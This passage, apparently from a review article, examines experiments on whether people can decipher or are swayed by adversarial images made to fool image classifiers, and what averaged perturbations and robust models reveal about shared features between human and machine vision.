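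Participants chose the machine's label for the patched photographs 73.5% of the time, and agreement was above chance for all 22. Here the noise often seems to depict something. The attack's creators had noticed that some patches look like miniature versions of the target, and *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* reproduces two clear cases, a rock beauty (a tropical fish) and a milk jug. Seeing five reference photographs of each class they could choose also helped participants pick the machine's label.

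The 3D objects gave a weaker result, 59.6%, and some of the matches may have had nothing to do with the texture. One object was a dog that the machine labelled "airedale", a breed of terrier. Anyone would probably pick "airedale" over a random foil without looking for a perturbation.

### Changing the foils and the images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. If so, participants should agree with the network much less often when every label shares the feature. The researchers took ten of the 48 patterned images and gave each one three alternative labels that also seemed to fit. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.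 A second group saw the same images with random alternatives and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The network had given its own label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 labels available.

The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, so Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the thing named. They then tested new participants on the best and worst images for ten labels, with random foils. The network was equally confident about both sets, but human agreement with it was well above chance for the best images and significantly below chance for the worst, where people tended to choose a different label. An earlier conference version of this work, *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), had reported that agreement could range from well below chance to well above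 it, depending on such choices.

In two further experiments, researchers looked for images on which people do no better than chance. One used fooling images evolved against a digit classifier. People agreed with the labels of the patterned images slightly more often than chance. This is unsurprising, since Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that the patterns labelled "1" tend to contain vertical bars. With digit images made of static, agreement was at chance.

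In the other experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by adjusting random noise with gradients until AlexNet or another classifier, ResNet-18, was more than 99% confident of a chosen label. Participants saw a label with example photographs and picked which of three such images matched it. They scored at chance overall, and no individual image did significantly better than chance. These images apparently had nothing like the visible blobs that people could use in the evolved static of Experiment 4.

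### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone proposed a general rule about which attacks people can decipher. They called it the "knowable noise" conjecture and gave it three conditions:

- The attack produces noise that is visible to a physical sensor, such as the human eye.
- The adversarial image is robust, meaning that it still works after changes such as rotation and rescaling, and it transfers to other models.
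- The system under attack recognises a wide range of images with human-level accuracy.

According to the conjecture, when all three conditions hold, the attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class. In the 2018 preprint of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the first condition was originally just "noise that is visible".

Zhou and Firestone had two reasons for setting aside images like the panda. A small rotation or change of scale often restores the correct label, so such images are of limited use against a camera in the real world. The perturbation may also be too faint for people to see, or even too small to alter a pixel on a monitor. If people then failed to decipher it, we would learn about the limits of eyesight and displays but little about how people recognise objects.

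Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation for the gap between people and machines. The same evolutionary algorithm produced images that people could match and images that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the unmatched ones depend on invisible detail. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. The argument is convincing for patterned images but less so for static made with gradients. Viewers see plenty of noise in the static, but much of it may be the random starting point, and the adjustments that produce the machine's label could still be too fine to notice. Those images therefore may not meet the first condition, and the experiment did not select them for transfer either.

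The conjecture's supporting evidence doesn't seem to meet the third condition, human-level accuracy. The patterned images targeted AlexNet, which got 42.6% of its first-choice labels wrong on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Dujmović and colleagues ran a better test with images that transfer between networks. From 10,000 fooling images, they chose 20 that at least nine of ten different networks labelled identically. People picked the networks' label well above chance when the foils were random, but below chance when the foils shared the image's visible features. The conjecture is unclear about which comparison counts. These results support it if "resembling" a volcano means looking more like a volcano than like most other things, but count against it if the image must also look more like a volcano than like a foil with similar features, such as a table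 lamp. Drawn strokes, which meet the visibility condition by design, could provide another test.

### Firestone's answer, and the limits of forced choice

Firestone reviewed the critique by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which published his signed comments alongside it. He argued that he and Zhou had set out to refute one specific claim, that people find fooling images "totally unrecognizable", and that every reanalysis still showed agreement above chance. By analogy, he argued, the claim that a diet is totally ineffective is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most of them lose very little. He reported that Nguyen had since told him the phrase "totally unrecognizable" might have been "an overstatement".

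Firestone also objected to how the critics chose their foils. They had looked for labels that seemed to fit each image, then found that other people, who have similar vision, agreed. He made a similar complaint about the worst-looking images, which the critics had picked themselves in the first draft. In response, they added the poll of 100 people, and the drop in agreement remained. Firestone accepted that people were at chance on the gradient-made static, but he would attribute this to the limits of human eyesight.

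Firestone is right about the narrow claim that people can extract some relevant information from most of these images, as his and Zhou's data show. But the paper also described "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine, and Dujmović and colleagues replied that they were contesting such stronger statements and the similarity between human and machine vision that they imply. A mean agreement of 10% among 48 labels does not support statements that strong. Zhou and Firestone had already moderated one of them before publication. The preprint called human intuition a "far more reliable guide" to machine errors than people had imagined, and the published version dropped "far".

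Much of the dispute is about what a forced choice measures. Suppose an image lets a viewer narrow 48 labels down to ten that fit equally well, including the machine's. Choosing from all 48, the viewer will pick the machine's label 10% of the time. If the choice is between the machine's label and one other picked at random, the other label will fall outside the ten about four times in five, and by guessing in the remaining cases the viewer will score about 90%. The viewer has the same knowledge in both tests and hasn't identified the object in either. On the actual test images, participants scored 10% with 48 labels and 74% with two, which suggests that most of their knowledge was of this partial kind.

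Zhou and Firestone conceded that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images spontaneously and would have struggled without a list of labels. They pointed out that a classifier also has to choose from a fixed list. It cannot answer that an image only looks *like* a bagel, whereas a person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. They also argued that real situations can limit the options. A driver who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign has only a few other numbers to consider. That is a fair defence of forced choice for road signs, but it doesn't help a person who finds a strange patch in a photograph and doesn't know which of a thousand labels it might trigger.

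To test spontaneous recognition, experimenters would have to show people the image without any labels and ask what it looks like. Experiment 3b came close by asking "What is this?", but the 48 labels were still on the screen, and each was the machine's label for at least one image. Dujmović and colleagues also asked 20 people to write down three labels of their own for each of the transferable images, but they used the answers to find good foils, not to measure how often people come up with the machine's label unprompted.

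## Influence tests: whether faint changes shift human judgement

In an influence test, people judge the picture itself instead of guessing a machine's answer. Researchers at Google ran these tests on ordinary photographs with noise spread over the whole image, a case Zhou and Firestone left out. They found small but consistent shifts, even when the perturbation was limited to 2/255. A group at MIT found much larger shifts using robust models, but its perturbations were also larger.

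### Brief glimpses and the "false" condition

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, is the final version of a preprint mentioned earlier. They treated the human viewer as another model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. To improve transfer, they built each perturbation against ten classifiers at once. They also gave the classifiers an artificial retina, a first stage that blurs the image more towards the edges, as the eye does, so the attack couldn't rely on detail that a person looking at the centre would miss.

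In the experiment, 38 participants saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing, and pressed one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes at this speed even with clean photographs, so a weak influence may show up in their answers.

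In the main comparison, one of the two answers was correct, and a perturbation of 32/255 pushed the classifiers towards the other. The control images carried the same perturbation upside down, which kept the amount and texture of the noise but misaligned it with the picture. Flipping almost completely disabled the attack on two classifiers reserved for testing. People made more errors with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the same data again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

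People may have made more errors because the perturbation spoiled the cats' ears and muzzles, rather than because the cats looked like dogs. The flipped copy may have spoiled parts of the picture that matter less. In a later version with no time limit, people still made more errors with the unflipped perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accepted that such damage might explain some of the original effect.

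The "false" condition deals with this problem by making both answers wrong. For example, the picture shows an aeroplane perturbed towards either "dog" or "cat", and the participant has to choose one of the two. Damage to the aeroplane gives the viewer no reason to prefer the targeted animal. A viewer who generally favours the answer "dog" would score 50%, because half of the images target each class. The perturbation therefore has to carry some information about its target to push the score above 50%.

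Participants chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues plotted these rates but did not give the numbers, so the increase in errors is the better guide to the size of the effect in this study. The bias was reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

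The researchers deliberately made these changes large enough to notice. The budget in the "false" condition was 40/255, two and a half times the largest in the detection studies. The experiment did not establish whether smaller perturbations have any effect, or whether people with time to look are affected at all.

### Choosing between two versions of a photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included most of the earlier team, addressed both points with a different task. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions came from one photograph, participants couldn't choose based on its subject. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 online participants, about 100 for each class or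 pair of classes.

| Experiment | The two versions | Shift from 50% (95% interval) | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a cat made more cat-like to the classifiers, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points | the attack may just sharpen or blur the cat |
| 3 | another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points | the unmirrored version looks more distorted |
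| 4 | another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | the question is odd, and people may interpret it differently |

Experiment 4 is the most convincing. Participants saw the same kind of image pair in every block, but chose the more cat-like image in some blocks and the more truck-like image in others. Someone who always picked the sharper, brighter or more distorted image would match the target on one question and miss it on the other, averaging 50%. A viewer can only do better by responding to a difference specific to the class in the question.

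The shift grew with the budget. At 2/255, participants in Experiment 4 chose the targeted image 52% of the time, and the standardised effects in the other two experiments were about as small. Veerabadran and colleagues show the averages at the larger budgets only in a graph, but the overall average allows a rough estimate. If the shift averaged about 6 points across all four budgets and was 2 points at 2/255, it averaged about 7 points across the other three. At 16/255, participants therefore probably chose the targeted image more than 57% of the time.

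Several checks make a trivial explanation unlikely. The effect in Experiment 4 did not come from a few unusual images, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. Obvious noise, such as texture on a plain sky, did not seem to sway people more than hidden noise. When participants had to name what was in a single perturbed image, they made few errors even at 16/255.

The same perturbations affected a neural network far more. On the images where people chose the target 52% of the time, a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The network's bias also poorly predicted which images would sway people, with an image-by-image correlation between its bias and theirs of 0.13 to 0.29.

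### What a shift of two points amounts to

For one viewer, 52% is close to nothing. Suppose every choice is a coin toss unless the perturbation decides it. To produce 52%, the perturbation has to decide 4% of the choices, and half of those would have gone the same way anyway. It therefore changes about two answers in a hundred. In the terms of signal detection theory, sensitivity in a choice between two images is

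d′ = √2 · z(P)

where P is the share of choices that match the target. A P of 52% gives a d′ of 0.07, and 56% gives 0.21. The lowest d′ for noticing a perturbation in the detection tests was 0.88. Viewers could hardly discover such a bias in themselves, since it would take around 5,000 choices to distinguish 52% from 50% reliably. Each participant made 96, spread over four budgets, and the result is only statistically secure because the researchers pooled hundreds of people.

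The same shift can become predictable in a large group. If 100 people each make one choice, the targeted image wins a majority about 62% of the time. With 10,000 people it wins almost every time, and with a million it gets about 520,000 votes, give or take 500. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect can be weak in any individual and still reliable across a population.

The paired task is designed to produce a tie, but most judgements outside a laboratory aren't ties. In the bell-curve model, a change that raises a choice from 50% to 52% shifts a viewer's impression by 0.05 standard deviations. If 95% of people already give one answer, an equal shift against it lowers that to about 94.5%. In a group of a million, this would change about 5,000 answers, compared with 20,000 when opinion is evenly split, and fewer still if people were more certain to begin with.

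Single demonstrations can make the effect look larger than it is. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both Google studies, asked his audience which of two images with a perturbation budget of 2/255 looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the one perturbed towards "cat", which would be a 60–40 split. That was a rough count for one image, and he said the average bias at this budget was 2 to 3%.

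An average of 52% could come from a slight effect on everyone or a strong effect on a few people. People differ in how they read ambiguous images. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 handwritten digits that lie between two classes for a neural network, and collected 116,715 judgements of them from 246 people. A network tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's judgements about 5 percentage points more accurately than a network tuned to the whole group. The researchers then generated digits intended to make two particular people disagree, and these succeeded more often than a random baseline. The digits were new images rather than faint changes to photographs, but the results suggest that an attacker who knew a viewer's past answers could influence that viewer more than the group averages imply.

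### Larger shifts from robust models

The MIT study, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), found much larger effects. Its 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations came from four versions of the ResNet50 classifier, one ordinary and three robust, with each robust version trained to resist perturbations up to a different L2 norm.

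With the best of the robust models and an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary model had almost no effect. Random noise of the same size raised the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal within the same budget didn't work either. The effect must therefore depend on the pattern of the change as well as its size.

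Gaziv and colleagues call their L2 budget of 30 "low-norm", which is fair compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, typically about 130. But they note on their demonstration page that studies of attacks typically use budgets of 3 or less. An L2 norm of 30 is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 20/255, though some pixels may change far more. People began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a smaller budget of about 9, equivalent to changing every value by about 6/255.

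At the largest budget, it's debatable whether the perturbation fooled people or changed what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues could claim to have fooled people because viewers with unlimited time generally still named the original object. In the MIT study, more time didn't seem to help, as the share of changed answers at a budget of 20 was about the same whether people had 100 or 800 milliseconds. If nine viewers in ten no longer see a dog, "dog" is doubtful as the correct label. Gaziv and colleagues also describe recognisable features of the target classes in the changed images. Their results are best read as showing how small a change can turn a picture of one animal into a passable picture of another.

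The MIT result for the ordinary model is probably compatible with the Google studies, which mostly used ordinary models and did find an effect. A shift of two points in a choice between near-identical images would probably be undetectable in a nine-way choice about a single photograph, where the original animal dominates. The Google team also attacked several models together and, in the later study, made its perturbations survive rotation, rescaling and shifts of position. A perturbation made against one network without these constraints need not use features that other networks or people respond to.

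Newer studies examine how much robust models and people have in common. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) used subtle perturbations to steer chosen neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, but it measured brain activity, not judgement. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement directly. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

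The classifiers' average of about 50% is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because the test's design forces it. When two classifiers disagree and a person must pick one of their labels, exactly one classifier matches, so the average across the four has to be about 50% whatever people answer. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. The 17 other robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested are more informative, because they had no part in making the images. These models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues point out that a partial overlap like this can be enough for perturbations to transfer to people.

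### Responding without recognising

The Google experiments support the claim that a perturbation can carry information about a class, and that people can respond to that information without seeing anything that looks like the class. Neither detection nor labelling tests could establish this. The "false" condition and Experiment 4 show that the information is specific to the target. At 2/255, people in the detection tests barely noticed any change, and according to Google DeepMind (2024), participants in the paired task typically felt that their choice was arbitrary. The experimenters didn't ask people to describe what they saw in each image, so it is still an inference that they responded without seeing anything that looked like the class.

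The information may lie in edges and textures. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations broke up some outlines, strengthened others and altered surface texture, but they did not test this. In a further experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people preferred perturbations from self-attention models, which relate distant parts of an image directly, to those from convolutional models, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The preferred perturbations followed the outlines in the photograph more closely. But both images in each pair were altered towards the same class, and the experiment had no reversed question like the one in Experiment 4, so people may have been choosing the image with stronger edges whatever the question.

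These results come from a narrow set of judgements. The classes were familiar, such as cats, bottles and trucks, and some were easier to push people towards than others. Both Google papers raise the possibility of making a politician look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested it. Participants also had no option to answer "neither", and Dujmović and colleagues had already shown with fooling images how much such results depend on the answers offered. Veerabadran and colleagues told their participants that a machine was doing the same task, which may have encouraged some to guess its answers.

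The choice of attack matters at least as much. Elsayed and colleagues kept only images that had fooled all ten of their classifiers, or at least seven in the "false" condition, and the large shifts at MIT required robust models. Most attacks on a single ordinary classifier have neither advantage and probably sway people less, if at all.

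## Image analysis: shapes found inside pixel-level noise

The influence tests suggest that a faint perturbation can carry information about a class even when people see nothing in it. Researchers have also looked for that information in the perturbation itself, by processing the noise until a shape appears. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues averaged thousands of perturbations of the same photograph. People who saw only the average could usually name the object in the photograph. It is harder to establish whether each perturbation contained that object before the averaging, and whether the object causes the network's error.

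### Averaging 2,700 perturbations

Menn and colleagues guessed that a perturbation made against a single network looks like noise for two reasons: the network's gradient is noisy, and no network learns every useful feature of an object, so the perturbation alters only part of what a person would recognise. If so, averaging perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and fill in the missing parts.

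The researchers downloaded 274 image classifiers, kept four for testing and attacked the other 270. For each network they made ten copies of the photograph, added a little random noise to each copy and attacked every copy separately. The final pattern is the average:

V(x) = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here x is the photograph, Nᵢⱼ is the noise added to copy j for network i, and Vᵢ is the perturbation that the attack finds against network i. With m = 270 networks and n = 10 copies, the average covers 2,700 perturbations.

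This works like averaging repeated measurements. Suppose a shape contributes the same amount to every perturbation, while the noise is independent between perturbations, with standard deviation s. Averaging 2,700 perturbations keeps the shape at full strength but reduces the noise to s/√2,700, or about s/52. A shape one tenth as strong as the noise would be hard to spot in any single perturbation, but in the average it is about five times as strong as the remaining noise.

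The real reduction must be smaller, because the perturbations are not independent. If the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ, the noise in the average has standard deviation s·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/2,700). A correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction to a factor of about 10, and adding more networks would barely improve it. Some correlation is likely, since the ten copies for each network pass through the same weights and many networks share a design or training photographs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, acknowledge a similar problem with the networks in their study, which were all trained on ImageNet.

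Averaging also preserves anything the networks have in common, whether it is a shape or noise, so someone has to look at the result to see whether it depicts anything.

Menn and colleagues also attacked the original photograph without added noise, once per network, and the average of those 270 perturbations still showed the shapes, though less distinctly. The loss of clarity is expected, since averaging 270 independent perturbations reduces their noise by a factor of only about 16.

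### The masking and generation effects

In untargeted attacks, the averaged pattern resembles the object in the photograph with its light and dark reversed. For a photograph of a great white shark, for instance, the pattern shows a shark-shaped outline. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding the pattern to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object, which reduces the network's score for the correct class.

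Targeted attacks tend to produce traits of the target class, which the researchers call the generation effect. When they attacked a photograph of a Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target, the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. With "cock" as the target, a hen gained a larger, redder crest and brighter feathers.

The evidence for the generation effect is weaker. The researchers chose pairs of closely related classes because the traits tend to cancel out when the classes are far apart. Perturbations from different networks make a hen look like a cock in roughly the same way, but there are many ways to make a car look more like a snake. To display the effect, the researchers also scaled up the perturbations until the largest change was 0.5, half the full range of a pixel, so the tiger stripes are much stronger in the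 published pictures than in the attack.

The masking effect appeared with very different attacks. Three of the five use gradients: the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes many small steps; the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack; and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest boundary between classes. The other two, Square and One-pixel, make random changes and keep the ones that work. The patterns from the gradient attacks also resembled one another more after averaging. Inside the object's outline, their cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated patterns and 1 for identical ones up to scale, was 0.13 to 0.31 for perturbations from a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging.

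"Hidden" may be the wrong word for these shapes, because an individual perturbation may not contain one. In this experiment, each One-pixel attack perturbation changed just three pixels, too few to depict a lemon or a shark. The shape appears only when thousands of these perturbations are combined, because it maps the places where changing a pixel tends to worsen the network's performance. Perturbations from the gradient attacks cover the whole image, so each could contain a faint picture of the object, but a shape in their average doesn't prove that it does.

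### Whether people recognised the object

To test recognition, Menn and colleagues used ten photographs from each of 20 classes, including tree frog, ambulance, pizza and teapot. They split the 200 averaged BIM patterns into four sets and asked twelve people per set to choose the best label for each pattern from the list of 20. Excluding the highest and lowest scorers in each set, average accuracy was 80.7%, against 5% for guessing. They tested the other attacks, and perturbations from a single network, on VGG-16, one of the four classifiers they had kept for testing, and not on people.

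| Attack | People, averaged patterns | VGG-16, averaged patterns | VGG-16, single-network patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 80.7% | 56.0% | 5.5% |
| CW | not tested | 38.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 38.0% | 5.0% |

The result for people is far too high to come from guessing, and dropping two of the twelve scorers can't have changed it much. The averaged patterns are clearly recognisable. VGG-16 is a poor substitute for people in the last column, because people did much better than VGG-16 on the averaged BIM patterns and might also beat chance on single-network patterns that VGG-16 cannot classify.

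Results on handwritten digits suggest that, in simple images, some shapes are clear in a single perturbation without averaging. A test network identified the original digit from 46% of single-network CW perturbations, compared with 10% for guessing, and averaging did not improve this (44%). For BIM and DeepFool, averaging raised accuracy from under 20% to 57% and 68%, respectively. With small colour photographs, accuracy on single-network perturbations was at chance for all three attacks.

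Before showing the patterns to people, the researchers reversed light and dark to undo the masking effect, then stretched each pattern to the average brightness and contrast of an ImageNet photograph. The standard deviation of pixel values in ImageNet is about 0.23 on the 0–1 scale. The BIM attack changed no value by more than 0.02, so its patterns had a standard deviation of at most 0.02, and the stretching increased their contrast at least elevenfold. Stretching doesn't create a shape, but people recognised an enhanced negative of the average perturbation, which is very different from seeing the object in the attacked photograph.

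Menn and colleagues did avoid another artefact by leaving out clipping, so that any resemblance would come from the attack itself. Attack programs usually clip the altered image to keep every value between 0 and 1. A fully white pixel can then only get darker, so reversing the perturbation makes that pixel bright again and leaves a faint copy of the photograph in the pattern.

The most important limitation is that participants named the original object, not the network's mistaken label. In the paper's main example, one network correctly classified a tree frog with 87.5% confidence. The averaged pattern shows a frog, but applying it made the network classify the image as "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence. Someone who recognised the frog in the pattern would learn what the attack had weakened, but would have no particular reason to predict a chameleon. Zhou and Firestone asked people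 to guess the machine's label, so the 80.7% score is not comparable with any of theirs.

### Whether the shape does the damage

Menn and colleagues also tested whether the averaged patterns still fool networks. They set every change to +0.02 or −0.02 according to its sign, so that all the perturbations had the same size. On the three test networks that were not used to make either kind of perturbation, BIM perturbations from a single network reduced accuracy to 63.3%, while the averaged ones reduced it to 13.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The patterns that the 270 networks have in common are therefore very effective against other networks.

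The results for ResNet-50 count against the researchers' conclusion that averaging left the essence of the perturbations intact. The single-network perturbations, which they made against ResNet-50, reduced its accuracy to 0%. The averaged ones left it at 13%, even though they were much better at fooling the other networks. So the perturbations that did more damage to ResNet-50 were the ones in which VGG-16 could recognise nothing. At least part of their effect may come from details specific to ResNet-50, which averaging would remove.

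Another experiment split each averaged pattern into the parts inside and outside the object's outline. The four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Changes inside the outline reduced this to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while changes to the background reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. Objects covered slightly less area than backgrounds, so the number of pixels changed does not explain the difference. In a version without the added noise, background changes five times as large never reduced accuracy below 61.4%.

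These results show that the attack works mainly through the object, but they don't show that it works through a recognisable shape. Menn and colleagues counted everything inside the outline as a "human-identifiable feature", whether or not anyone could identify it. Networks presumably get most of their evidence from the object, so noise there might also do more damage than noise in the background. Cutting up the single-network perturbations in the same way would be a useful control. If the part inside the outline were again much more harmful, location would explain much of the result without any visible shape.

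### Predictive features that people cannot see

A well-known rival account holds that perturbations work through patterns that are useful to networks but meaningless to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

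E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all images. A useful feature is also robust if it still points to the correct label, on average, after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use a non-robust feature as readily as ears or a tail.

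To show that such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

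The wrong labels were random in one version, while in the other each class always received the same wrong label, such as "deer" for every cat. A network that learned only from the visible objects in this second version would call real cats "deer" and score near zero. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy on normal test images, where guessing would score 10%.

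| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| perturbed, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The perturbations therefore contain information that helps classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues say people can neither perceive nor understand this information, and argue that explanations of a network that uses it cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Their experiment supports the claim about perception better than the claim about understanding. The altered images look almost the same as the originals, so people evidently don't notice the information, but they might understand it if someone isolated and enlarged it.

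Menn and colleagues offer this as a partial reinterpretation. If a perturbation towards "deer" contains faint deer-like traits, the new network could learn from those traits even though the picture shows a cat. Their evidence for this is thin, because the relabelled images came from targeted attacks on one network, often between unrelated classes, and they found the generation effect hardest to see under those conditions. However, training on thousands of perturbed images is a kind of averaging, so a network could learn a trait that is too faint to see in any one image but recurs in all those perturbed towards "deer". Someone could test the idea by extracting what the new network has learned about deer and asking people to name it.

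The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a feature can be recognisable without being robust. For example, a network might score "frog" with a weighted sum of pixels whose weights form a picture of a frog. Anyone would recognise that picture on a screen, but if it covers thousands of pixels, an attacker could reverse the score with a tiny change to each one, so the feature would be non-robust. Features like this could cause the masking effect.

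Crawford and colleagues show that some perturbations contain nothing useful to learn. They built attacks that fool one network while four others, identical except for their random starting weights, still give the correct answer. Training on these relabelled images produced accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. The researchers call such perturbations "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, 85.7% of these images reverted to their original label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label.

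Bugs are more common at smaller budgets. The researchers measured how much each perturbation changed the combined output of the four other networks, on a scale where 1 is the change from swapping in a real photograph of the other class. At 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary network scored below 0.1, but at 8/255 only 0.2% did. Menn and colleagues used about 5/255 for their BIM attack, so some of their single-network perturbations may have been partly bugs. Averaging over 270 networks would remove those parts, which makes the average a biased sample of what perturbations contain.

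### Why perturbations of robust models resemble objects

In perturbations made with robust models, researchers can often see the target object without averaging. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that perturbations which fool these models show prominent features of the target class. Other researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. It fits the MIT finding that perturbations from robust models changed what people saw, while those from an ordinary model had almost no effect.

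Ilyas and colleagues explain the property with a simple model of two classes. In an example with invented numbers, one feature measures overall shape and averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The other measures a fine texture and averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features are equally informative because their class averages are all one standard deviation from zero.

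The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for texture. Its gradient therefore points mostly towards texture, even though the two classes differ mostly in shape. An attacker who follows the gradient changes the texture and barely affects what a person would call the object.

Robust training makes the classifier behave as though both features varied more than they do. For one setting of the attacker's strength, Ilyas and colleagues' formula raises the variances to about 2.6 for shape and 1.1 for texture. The weights become 0.38 and 0.09, so the gradient is now about four times as large for shape as for texture. A perturbation along this gradient moves the picture roughly from one class towards the other, and the change looks like part of an object. The calculation is exact only for this simple model, but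 it shows how the effect can arise without anyone training the classifier to match human vision.

Menn and colleagues suggest another mechanism, which they did not test directly. Adversarial training tends to make gradients small, so it removes noise, which makes a gradient larger without improving accuracy. Keeping gradients small also spreads weight evenly across neighbouring pixels. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same output as weights of 1 and 0, but the even weights have a smaller sum of squares (0.5 instead of 1). A model with even weights responds to both pixels, so a perturbation would fill in more of the shape.

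Srinivas and Bordt (2023) give a more general explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Natural photographs make up a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and this part is called the data manifold. Most small changes to a photograph move it off the manifold by adding grain that no camera would produce. If a classifier is mostly insensitive to those changes but still sensitive to changes that lead to other plausible photographs, its gradient must lie roughly along the manifold, and changes in that direction look natural.

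Srinivas and Bordt prove a version of this and find the pattern in networks made robust by three different methods. They also identify a regime of excessive robustness, so more robustness is not always better. They measured perceptual alignment by comparing the networks' gradients with those of image-generating models, not by asking people. Their results explain why the perturbations look natural but don't show that people can name what the perturbations depict.

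Perturbations made against robust networks also have to be larger, so they would be easier to see than those made against ordinary networks even if both had the same structure. Crawford and colleagues estimated how large a change must be to alter features that other networks share. On CIFAR-10, the smallest effective change averaged about 3/255 for an ordinary network and 13/255 for a robust one.

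### One pattern for many photographs

Akhtar and colleagues dispute the claim that only robust models have features people can recognise. They find it paradoxical that a network could do a human task so well using features that have nothing to do with human vision. They think the usual perturbations are misleading because each is made for a single photograph and reflects that photograph's details as well as how the network behaves in general. So they looked for a single perturbation that works on many photographs.

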